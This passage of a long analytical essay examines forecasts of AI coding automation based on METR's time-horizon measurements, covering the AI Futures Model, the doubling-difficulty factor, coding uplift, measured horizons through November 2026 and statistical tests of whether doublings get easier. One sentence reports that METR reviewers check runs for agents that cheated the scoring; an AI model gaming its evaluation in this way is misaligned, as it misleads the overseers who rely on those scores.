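A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, or more than two doublings behind. It therefore has more doublings left when growth slows, and each of those takes longer.

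The choice of milestone threshold therefore matters more in this model as the threshold rises, whereas it matters less in AI 2027's model, where each doubling takes less time than the last. The delays are even longer if the bend in the Llama and Qwen data is real. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the bend, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

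These dates depend on one company's plans as of 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative. They also built a website that converts any projection of computing power into a projection of time horizons.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues replaced AI 2027's model with a new one, the AI Futures Model, which they describe in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Here too the horizon depends on effective compute, but AI labour can speed up research and the doublings can become easier or harder. The forecast has three steps:

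1. Convert past release dates into amounts of effective compute, and plot the horizon against those.
2. Extend the curve to the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs, and read off the effective compute required.
3. Simulate how soon the leading company gets there, given its chips, its staff and the help it receives from AI.

The measured horizon matters only in the first two steps. In the third, AI adds coding labour, but experiments still need computing power. Lifland recalled on AXRP that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold in the model. The developers are very unsure of this limit and give a 90% interval of 2 to about 200. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, extra labour has no effect.

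With Lifland's median estimates, the new model puts the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model put it in January 2027, assuming that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. About two of the five years' difference come from a weaker effect of AI on research, and two more come from changes in how the forecasters model computing power and staff. They now project slower growth in both and treat experiments as an input that labour can't fully replace.

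One reader thought they had chosen the wrong axis. The reader pointed out that the performance of computer chips followed a straight line against calendar time for decades, and fitted less well against the industry's revenue and investment. Another reader replied with a 2013 study of 62 technologies, in which costs followed cumulative production slightly better than time. Time did almost as well because production usually grew exponentially. Time horizons have the same problem, because forecasts based on calendar time and on computing power differ only once the growth of computing power changes.

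### How much easier each doubling gets

The model's most disputed parameter is the "doubling difficulty growth factor", or *d*. It is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute needed for one doubling of the horizon, divided by the number needed for the previous doubling. At *d* = 1, every doubling requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, which is Whitfill and colleagues' power law. Each doubling is easier than the last if *d* is below 1 and harder if it is above 1.

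The arithmetic is the same as for AI 2027's shrink factor, with effective compute in place of months. If the first doubling of the horizon takes *D* orders of magnitude of effective compute, and each later doubling takes *d* times as many as the one before, with *d* below 1, the horizon becomes infinite after *D*/(1 − *d*) orders of magnitude.

Kwa's METR note puts algorithmic progress at fivefold a year. Combined with his figure of 2.6-fold annual growth in computing power, this means effective compute grows 13-fold a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. If the horizon doubles every five and a half months, each doubling takes about half an order of magnitude of effective compute. The table shows how many orders of magnitude of effective compute each threshold requires, using that value for *D*, a starting 80% horizon of half an hour, and a working year of 2,000 hours.

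| Difficulty factor | 1 year | 3 years | 125 years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 1 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 9.5 | never |
| *d* = 0.99 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 50 |
| *d* = 0.95 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 10 |
| *d* = 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |

If effective compute grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, the horizon becomes infinite after four and a half years with *d* = 0.9, nine years with 0.95 and 45 years with 0.99. If it grows half as fast, each of these times doubles. A shortage of chips therefore delays the infinite horizon but doesn't prevent it, unless effective compute stops growing before it reaches the required amount.

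The table also shows that the choice of threshold matters more if the pace slows. With *d* = 1, raising the threshold from three years to 125 delays the projected date by about two and a half years at the present pace and nearly five at half that pace. With *d* = 0.9, the delay is less than six months at the present pace and less than a year at half that pace.

AI research itself could make effective compute grow faster and faster. The forecasters consider whether, once AIs do all the research, better research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) would be enough on its own to make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. This happens in 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings, but in the median case each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The model also caps intelligence, so the feedback loop can't run forever. With *d* = 1, the loop could therefore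 make the horizon extremely long but not infinite.

### Why the forecasters put the factor below 1

Lifland told AXRP that he gives a 90% probability to values of *d* below 1, with a wide spread. In AI 2027's model, he gave shrinking doublings 45%. He chose the new values mostly by introspection. He wrote down how hard he thought various increases in horizon were compared with one another, without looking at what this implied for *d*, and then picked the values that best fitted those judgements, though no single value fitted them all.

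He also gave some weight to fitting past data, but uneasily. His belief that growth will eventually be superexponential doesn't depend much on that data, so it seemed odd to use it to set the strength of the effect.

Kokotajlo still relies on the argument from definition. He takes a horizon of *X* to mean that one should hire a human for coding tasks much longer than *X* and use the AI for much shorter ones. He accepts that such a horizon could become infinite in a sudden jump. But nobody knows when the jump would come, so the probability that it has happened by a given date should still rise fairly smoothly. A smooth superexponential curve is one way to represent that.

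Kokotajlo leaned against counting the recent speed-up as support. He thought a more likely explanation was that companies began expanding reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base in 2024. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the computing power for training, they can't keep expanding it at that rate, so he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average. Progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where nobody expects superexponential growth. He thought it possible but unlikely that the speed-up was the acceleration expected a year or two before horizons become infinite.

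A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a superintelligent AI is a finite system, so its horizon might reach 10,000 years but could never be infinite. The reply was that exponentials are generally much more common, but METR's trend is a special case. The reader may well be right that a horizon can't be infinite, but this model's curve, like AI 2027's, only has to hold up to the threshold.

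### The dates when the factor changes

Kwa found that the difficulty factor alone can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo ran the model with his own settings and *d* = 1, and got 2034 instead of 2029. When he also shortened the present doubling time to four months, he got 2030.

One reader who set the factor to 1 (constant difficulty) on the model's website reported 2042. This is consistent with a test by one of the model's developers, who raised the factor to 0.99, left everything else at its starting value, and got January 2040. Going from 0.99 to 1 should slightly increase the computing power required, and by 2040 computing power grows slowly enough in the model that a small increase can take two years. But Kwa's 2049 and Kokotajlo's 2034 also assume a factor of 1, so the 15 years between them must come from other settings.

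The same developer tried to delay the Automated Coder to 2040 by changing only the milestone threshold, but couldn't do it even at the highest value the website allows. Also raising the factor *d* to 0.95 moved the date to July 2038. At the starting value of *d*, then, the threshold has a limited effect on the date, as those who expect an unbounded horizon say it should.

Another reader questioned whether the factor should affect the date at all, since the argument from definition gives no reason to expect the capabilities themselves sooner. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an Automated Coder needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and that this corresponds to a ten-year horizon on an exponential curve. If she learns that the curve bends upwards and passes ten years at 100 times today's effective compute, she might conclude that ten years was too low a threshold.

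The reply in defence of the model was that a very long horizon is direct evidence of an Automated Coder, so it is reasonable to require one. This argument works if the forecaster has good reasons for the threshold that don't depend on the curve. Kokotajlo was also unsure whether he should have kept his threshold fixed when he switched to an exponential, since the switch changes what a given horizon means.

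### From 125 years to one

Lifland's threshold in December 2025 was an 80% horizon of 125 years, and Kokotajlo's was three years. Kwa thought both were far longer than an AI would need to automate so much coding that experiments and research taste became the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was far longer than necessary. Another reader defended such high figures as an allowance for employees' unwritten knowledge, which METR's test tasks don't require.

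In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo lowered his threshold from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved to mid-2030.

In a rough calculation, the lower threshold shortens the wait less than the faster pace does. An 80% horizon of one hour, slightly less than METR's figure for Opus 4.6, must double 12.6 times to reach three working years and 11 times to reach one. If every doubling takes the same time, the faster pace shortens the wait from 69 months to 50, and the lower threshold shortens it by another six. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the faster pace shortens the wait from 40 months to 29, and the lower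 threshold shortens it by another two.

The revision also shows how little the measurements constrain the threshold. Opus 4.6's results on tasks of an hour or a day can't show whether replacing a company's programmers requires a horizon of one year or three. Kokotajlo changed the number because the agent was better than he had expected, which suggests that he relied on his impression of the agent for a judgment that the horizon was supposed to provide.

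### Forecasts without a horizon

Kwa had already left the horizon out of the model he published in February because he considered the horizon too poorly defined to determine the difficulty factor. This METR model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It tracks the fraction *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do, which rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. People do the remaining tasks, so their labour goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as far, which is twice as far when AI does half the tasks and 100 times as far when it does 99%.

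Kwa cautiously assumed that the fraction never reaches 100% and that horizons don't grow superexponentially. In the middle of his range, getting from 50% to 99% takes about 500,000 times as much effective compute, or five years of growth at the present pace. Even with these assumptions, the median date for 99% is 2032. A developer of the AI Futures Model thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of this happening before 2040, and Kwa said he was more uncertain than its results implied. Still, his result means that AI could take over nearly all AI research by the early 2030s even if doubling the horizon never gets easier.

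In August 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead made a similar change. They wrote that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that perhaps no finite one does. They kept the horizon as one of three ways to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and added the leading AI company's revenue as another. They gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

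An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method extrapolates the part above 1. If this part doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months the uplift is

*U* = 1 + (*U*₀ − 1) · 2^(*t*/*D*)

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift *U*₀ of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

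The choice of threshold matters much less here. Using the full AI Futures Model's figure of 32 for the uplift of an Automated Coder, instead of 20, would delay the date by less than four months. By contrast, a one-year and a 125-year horizon are seven doublings apart. The forecasters also expect uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially, but the exact shape of the curve matters less because so few doublings are left.

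The present uplift is harder to determine. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 1.25 in one survey and at 4 in another seven months later. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but the result was biased downwards because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from an uplift of 1.04 would move Kokotajlo's date to 2030, and starting from 4 would move it to autumn 2027. Better measurements may not come soon. Filan, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland for AXRP, said METR was struggling to measure uplift because people no longer want to work without AI.

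### What the agreement is worth

Kokotajlo got basically the same answer from the horizon, uplift and revenue methods. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the dates, and he took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. He also compared events with the AI 2027 story and judged that they were moving at about 75% of its pace. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

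This is weaker support than four independent forecasts would give. One person chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three use the same model of how fast effective compute will grow. An error in that model would shift the dates from all three methods together. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he settled on his inputs for it. Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he lowered this to 60% because he thought the model was overconfident.

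In the August update, the forecasters acknowledge two main weaknesses of the horizon method, both of which critics had already raised. titotal and Kwa had objected that the dates depended on a growth curve nobody could measure, and Kwa had also questioned the threshold. Anyone who still bases a date on a one-year or ten-year horizon has to explain why that length is the right one.

Those who expect an unbounded horizon also gain some support. If no finite horizon is enough for an Automated Coder, then the argument from definition was right about that milestone, and the horizon must be infinite when an Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo's forecast date has also stayed near 2028 without relying mainly on shrinking doubling times. But this weakens the link between the forecast and an infinite horizon, because companies could automate coding in 2028 whether or not the horizon is infinite by then.

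Computing power still limits the new method, because uplift in the full model depends on effective compute. With Kokotajlo's numbers, though, the last doublings would be over by about the time Whitfill and colleagues expect OpenAI's growth in computing power to slow. If uplift took seven months to double instead of five, or started from 1.2 instead of 2, some of those doublings would come after the slowdown began.

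## Measured horizons speed up and outgrow the tests, January to November 2026

While the AI Futures Project's forecasters were moving away from the time horizon, METR found it growing faster than the original trend implied. The best agents' horizons rose from a little over two hours in August 2025 to about a working week in November 2026. Along the way, the agents solved so many of METR's longest tasks that METR could no longer measure their horizons precisely. Horizons have clearly grown faster since 2024 than before, but it is much less clear whether the doubling time is still shrinking.

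### From two hours to a working week

| Model | METR's result | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

Taken at face value, these results show growth speeding up and then slowing down. Between the releases of o3 and GPT-5, the horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every six and a half months. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 a doubling took a little over three months, and from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 only two. The horizon then grew from 12 hours to 40 in the nine months between METR's results for Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, a rate of one doubling every five months.

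Most of these swings are probably noise. Cotra reported a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. At the low end, Opus 4.6 was hardly better than Opus 4.5, while at the high end the horizon doubled almost four times in the two and a half months between the two releases.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published a forecast in January 2026. Her median for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later she called this much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours on tasks like METR's, though she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check. A horizon of a working week in November is at the top of her January range and well short of her March guess.

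### Running out of long tasks

In September 2025, when the best agents had horizons of about two hours, METR's hardest tasks took people six to ten hours. Rein described one of them in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The agent gets an altered version of MD5, an algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and must find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Rein thought METR had only estimated how long this takes a person.

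METR released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons had taken contractors eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones. The revision removed some flawed tasks and, by the count in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

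The new tasks were soon too easy as well. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set that take people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

METR's formula shows why this widens the interval. If an agent still succeeds at more than half of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve past its data to find the horizon. If an agent succeeds at 60% of eight-hour tasks, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, its horizon is 13 hours. At 70%, which means two more successes in a set of 19 tasks, the horizon is 21 hours. If the log-odds fall by only 0.3 per doubling, the agent with 70% has a horizon of 57 hours.

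The fitting procedure also matters more in this situation. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fit that keeps the curve's parameters from taking extreme values. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

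METR doesn't measure every important model. A full evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. It involves about a thousand runs, six for each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for agents that cheated the scoring. METR had published no horizon for several models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Such gaps can make growth look slow for a few months and then sudden.

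By autumn METR was judging new models partly by means other than measured time horizons. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR relied mainly on one task, a version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

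### The report of 20 November

METR's next large update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones and tasks that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra was among the models that could finish tasks of about a working week. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, describes the trend as exponential.

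Most of the human completion times for the longer tasks are estimates, a weakness METR acknowledges. If every time were wrong by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, but an error in only the longest tasks would change it. A 40-hour week is about four doublings from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR's reports on the two came a little over 15 months apart, which gives 3.7 months per doubling. If the week-long tasks actually take a person 20 hours, there were only three doublings, and each took nearly five months.

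Results were much weaker on the open-ended tasks, which test judgment. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, but performance on that task is improving. According to Faisal, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but it rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

Two ratings a year apart can't give a doubling time. METR has few tasks of this kind, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is sceptical of fast timelines, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

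So the 3.6-month figure applies to work that a program can check. Horizons appear to be far shorter on work that AI companies assign to their own models, as Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures published by OpenAI and Google.

### One exponential, a break, or a date of divergence

The estimated doubling time is shorter for periods that begin later. METR's January revision put it at 196 days for 2019–2025 and 131 days for models since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written in response to the revision, gives about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025 and about three months for those released in 2025 alone.

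Superexponential growth would produce this pattern. A single speed-up around the start of 2024 would produce most of it, because a period that begins earlier includes more of the slow years. But if the pace changed only once, the figures for 2024–2025 and for 2025 alone should agree. They differ by a month, which is weak evidence against a single speed-up because the figure for 2025 alone is based on so few models.

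The original trend alone now fits the measurements badly. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, it would have reached about nine hours by November 2026. METR's result is about four times that, so anyone who still believes in one unchanged exponential has to argue that METR's recent figures are too high by about that factor.

The next table extends four curves from November 2026. The last three start from a horizon of 40 hours. The second assumes a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, and the third assumes a return to METR's old doubling time of seven months. In the fourth, the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. Horizons given in years are in working years.

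| Growth | November 2026 | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential since 2019 | 9 hours | 18 hours | 34 hours | 120 hours | 450 hours |
| Break in 2024, pace then constant | 40 hours | 130 hours | 400 hours | 2 years | 20 years |
| Fast pace ends now | 40 hours | 70 hours | 130 hours | 430 hours | 1,400 hours |
| Finite-time divergence | 40 hours | 130 hours | 580 hours | 28 years | infinite |

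A constant doubling time and finite-time divergence imply almost the same horizon for the next six months. After a year they differ by half a doubling, but the interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans more than three and a half doublings. The difference takes about two years to become as wide as that interval. By then METR would need tasks that take a person years, and it had trouble measuring horizons above 16 hours. Measuring more models would help somewhat because random errors partly cancel out, but errors in the tasks would remain because every model attempts the same ones.

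METR does not fit an S-shaped curve because the early part of one looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it levels off. Similarly, the early part of a diverging curve is of very little use for estimating when it diverges.

The figures from January and November slightly favour a constant doubling time. If doublings took about 3.5 months in January and each later one took 10% less time, a doubling in November should have taken about 2.5 months. METR's November figure was 3.6 months. The evidence is weak because both figures are averages over earlier models, which would only partly reflect a recent acceleration, and because METR changed its tasks in between.

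That agrees with the switch to a faster exponential that Rein guessed at, with very low confidence, in September 2025. METR had not yet measured Opus 4.5 or any later model, so those models' results are a fair test of his guess. More than a year later, a doubling time of about four months still describes the results reasonably well.

### Whether the fast pace was temporary

Like Kokotajlo, *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that can't last. It predicts that the doubling time will return to seven months in 2026 or 2027.

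Even a temporary speed-up has lasting effects. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons are about ten times as long as they would have been at the old pace, a gain equal to two extra years of ordinary progress. According to the essay, this cost companies little extra, because their spending on computing power grew no faster than before. If so, horizons depend less on total computing power than in Whitfill and colleagues' model, at least while a new training method is spreading.

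The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, so the speed-up is not just a product of METR's choice of tasks. A general improvement in training seems to explain it better than the argument from skills, which concerns the length of tasks and gives no reason for scores on short questions to rise faster.

Some readers of the essay thought the slowdown had already begun, because the 80% horizon was growing more slowly than the 50% horizon. One of them saw stagnation after GPT-4, a rapid rise as reinforcement learning expanded, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. The measurements support this view. The 80% horizon rose from 20 minutes for o3 to just over an hour for Opus 4.6 ten months later, doubling every six months. The 50% horizon doubled about every three and a half months over the same period.

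Another reader suggested that measurement errors had inflated the recent 50% horizons, and a third replied that some METR staff thought so too. METR's later analysis of its assumptions supports this. If we apply its correction for Opus 4.6's failures on very easy tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons both doubled about every four months after o3. The apparent slowdown at 80% may therefore come from those few failures, though a strict comparison would need the same correction for o3.

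METR's November result is evidence against the predicted slowdown. One of the essay's projections had the doubling time returning to seven months by the end of 2026, but in November it was still about half that. The essay's explanation may still be correct, with the slowdown coming in 2027.

A reader of Greenblatt's August 2025 post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, argued that the four-month doubling time already reflects easy improvements in training, so finding more of them would probably sustain the fast pace, not speed it up again.

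Another reader agreed with Kokotajlo that each doubling should be easier than the last, but thought that longer tasks would also slow training. An agent learning to do eight-month tasks might need more than two months to finish one attempt, so its horizon could hardly double every two months. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Two years along the diverging curve in the table, the horizon is 28 working years and the next doubling takes five weeks. An agent working day and night at five times a person's speed would need about 15 months to finish one task of that length. The horizon can grow this fast only if training on much shorter tasks is enough.

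### Software that a program can check

Greenblatt's view changed a lot between August 2025 and April 2026. Early in 2025 he had thought 50% horizons might reach eight hours by the summer, as companies expanded reinforcement learning and trained much larger models. GPT-5 then came out with a horizon of a little over two hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

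He expected doublings of around 170 days for the next two years, and a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. He allowed for slightly superexponential growth in that period but gave three reasons not to expect much of it before 80% horizons reached a month:

- A plain exponential still fitted the data well.
- In people, the skills for a task of a few months are the same as for one of a few years, but the skills for a day's or a week's work are not enough for several months'.
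- AIs would probably acquire such general skills at a later point than people do.

He gave a 10% or 15% chance that, before that one-month point, superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast as he expected. He thought Kokotajlo would say about 35%.

His forecast soon proved too slow. Doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's horizon would give 15 or 16 hours by November 2026, but METR's result was about 40 hours. METR's report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is closer to the 96-day pace he had considered unlikely. A faster exponential would also produce this result, so it does not show that he was wrong about superexponential growth.

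By April 2026 Greenblatt thought that growth was superexponential on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas, and he predicted horizons of years to decades on them by the end of the year. A month earlier, Cotra had described agents doing this kind of work. They had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) and converted a large game to run on a different system, projects that would each take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. She estimated that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified tasks, when METR's figure for the best agent was 12 hours.

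That gap of at least three doublings comes from the choice of tasks, so METR's chart can't confirm or refute Greenblatt's claim. METR's tasks are also checkable, but they are less precisely specified. The examples show that agents can finish some very large projects, but they don't show how the success rate falls as projects get larger. People also tend to publicise the successes. To establish superexponential growth, someone would have to run several generations of agents on a fixed set of such projects and record the failures as well.

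Cotra also doubts that the measure stays meaningful at this scale, because most projects of several months seem to her to be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work could make progress on a project of any size by splitting it among copies of itself.

She thinks this probably won't fully work. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that workers need no sense of the whole might take two months. At that ratio, splitting the work would only triple the length of the longest feasible project, which is about one and a half doublings. But agents are cheap and patient, so they could keep far more detailed records than human teams do. She therefore thinks the approach might work better than expected on many software projects, though she isn't sure how far it will go. A colleague at METR proposed measuring difficulty by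 the calendar time that a large team would need. By that measure, a project of many person-years that divides cleanly may be only a few weeks long.

### AI 2027 against the measurements

Doubts about AI 2027's curve appeared as soon as METR measured GPT-5. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models. One reader replied that this was strong evidence against the superexponential curve on AI 2027's graph, which passed four hours at the end of 2025. The reader couldn't see how any company would release a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon within the year.

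None did. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour in February 2026. But the curve on that graph did not come from the forecasters' model, and they later apologised for it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) finds that progress in METR's 80% horizons was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph, and 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the April 2025 model in which events move as fast as in the story.

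The second figure would have been nearly the same with constant doubling times, so its apparent success is little evidence that they are shrinking. AI 2027's central estimates start from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Leaving aside any help from AI, the horizon nine months later is 60 minutes if doubling times stay constant and 65 minutes if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

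By November 2026 the two versions are further apart, at about five and a half hours and 12 hours. Which one looks better depends on what 80% horizon corresponds to a 50% horizon of a 40-hour working week. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, as in METR's first paper, the 80% horizon is eight hours, which is between the two. If the ratio is the one METR found for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about three and a half hours, which is below both.

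Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded AI 2027's predictions about things other than time horizons. In February 2026, they estimated that progress across all the quantitative predictions had moved at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in February, though they consider this method a worse guide. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

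The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess, though they were very unsure, was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025.

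At 65% of the story's pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters moved this period to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected slower growth in computing power and staff. Applying a constant percentage is simple, but it assumes that reality follows the story's curve more slowly, including the acceleration at the end. If actual progress is exponential, it could match 75% of the story's pace while the story is also roughly exponential, and then fall further and further behind.

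The measure most relevant to that acceleration is how much AI speeds up AI research. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. By November, Mowshowitz considered it several months ahead of schedule, based on METR's assessment of research at Anthropic (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

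## Statistical checks on whether doublings get easier, October and November 2026

METR's measurements can't yet show whether doublings are getting shorter, because the competing growth curves barely differ over the next year. Another approach is to compare tasks of different lengths instead of results from different dates. If later doublings are easier, a 16-hour task should be only slightly harder for agents than an eight-hour one. Anyone with METR's results can check this without waiting for new models. Two papers and a reanalysis from autumn 2026 are relevant to this question.

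### The curve that easier doublings would produce

In METR's formula, every doubling of task length lowers an agent's log-odds of success by the same amount. A more general formula lets that amount vary:

logit *S* = *α* − *β* · *f*(log₂ *t*)

*α* is the agent's ability, *f* converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI, and *β* sets how strongly difficulty affects success. If *f* is a straight line, the formula reduces to METR's. The agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which *f* equals *α*/*β*.

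Suppose that doubling a task's length from one hour to two adds one unit of difficulty, and that each later doubling adds 10% less than the one before. All the doublings together then add no more than ten units, so even an endless task is only ten units harder than a one-hour task. If *α*/*β* rises at a constant rate, each doubling also takes 10% less time than the last, which is AI 2027's rule. On a graph of *f*, this rule is a curve that flattens as tasks get longer.

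The formula also separates the two kinds of acceleration. Inherent acceleration flattens *f*, while feedback acceleration makes *α* rise faster and leaves *f* unchanged. The fit doesn't use release dates, so faster research can't flatten *f*.

### A flat stretch among the short tasks

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated *f* in October 2026 from METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They used one spline for all the AIs. A spline is a smooth curve joined from several pieces, and theirs could bend anywhere but never slope downwards. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each AI, but this did no better than straight lines with a common slope.

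The fuller of Nguyen and Fithian's two versions also gives each task its own difficulty, which can lie above or below the curve. This approach comes from item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams, which estimates candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together. To test both versions, they fitted them to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both predicted better than straight lines on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest agents, all the fits were nearly the same.

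The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By almost every measure of success, an AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon.

Doublings differ in difficulty, and nearly four in a row required little extra ability. But these came early, when models of GPT-4's generation were at the frontier, and the doublings after them were harder. According to the argument from skills, the easier doublings should come later. There is no obvious flattening in the ability required between half an hour and about a day, the length of the longest tasks in the data.

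This is better evidence against a strong effect than against a weak one. There are five doublings between 30 minutes and 16 hours. Under AI 2027's rule, the fifth would add 66% as much difficulty as the first, and all five together would add 4.1 times as much as the first instead of 5 times. METR has only a few dozen tasks of eight hours or more, so a curve that slight could easily look like a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian did not test that curve.

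A flat stretch is also ambiguous, because length may have stopped adding difficulty or human time may be a poor guide to difficulty in that range. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and therefore doubted that human time was a good measure of difficulty for them. The weak correlation does not show that long videos are no harder than short ones. Random errors in the human times would also flatten the curve at the long end, because some of the tasks listed as longest would really be shorter.

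### What METR's straight line would miss

Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates for the frontier AIs were, after a change of units, almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons (*R*² = 0.996). These estimates matched METR's figures better than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own curve did. METR's chart may therefore show agents' ability on METR's tasks more accurately than it shows the length of task they can do.

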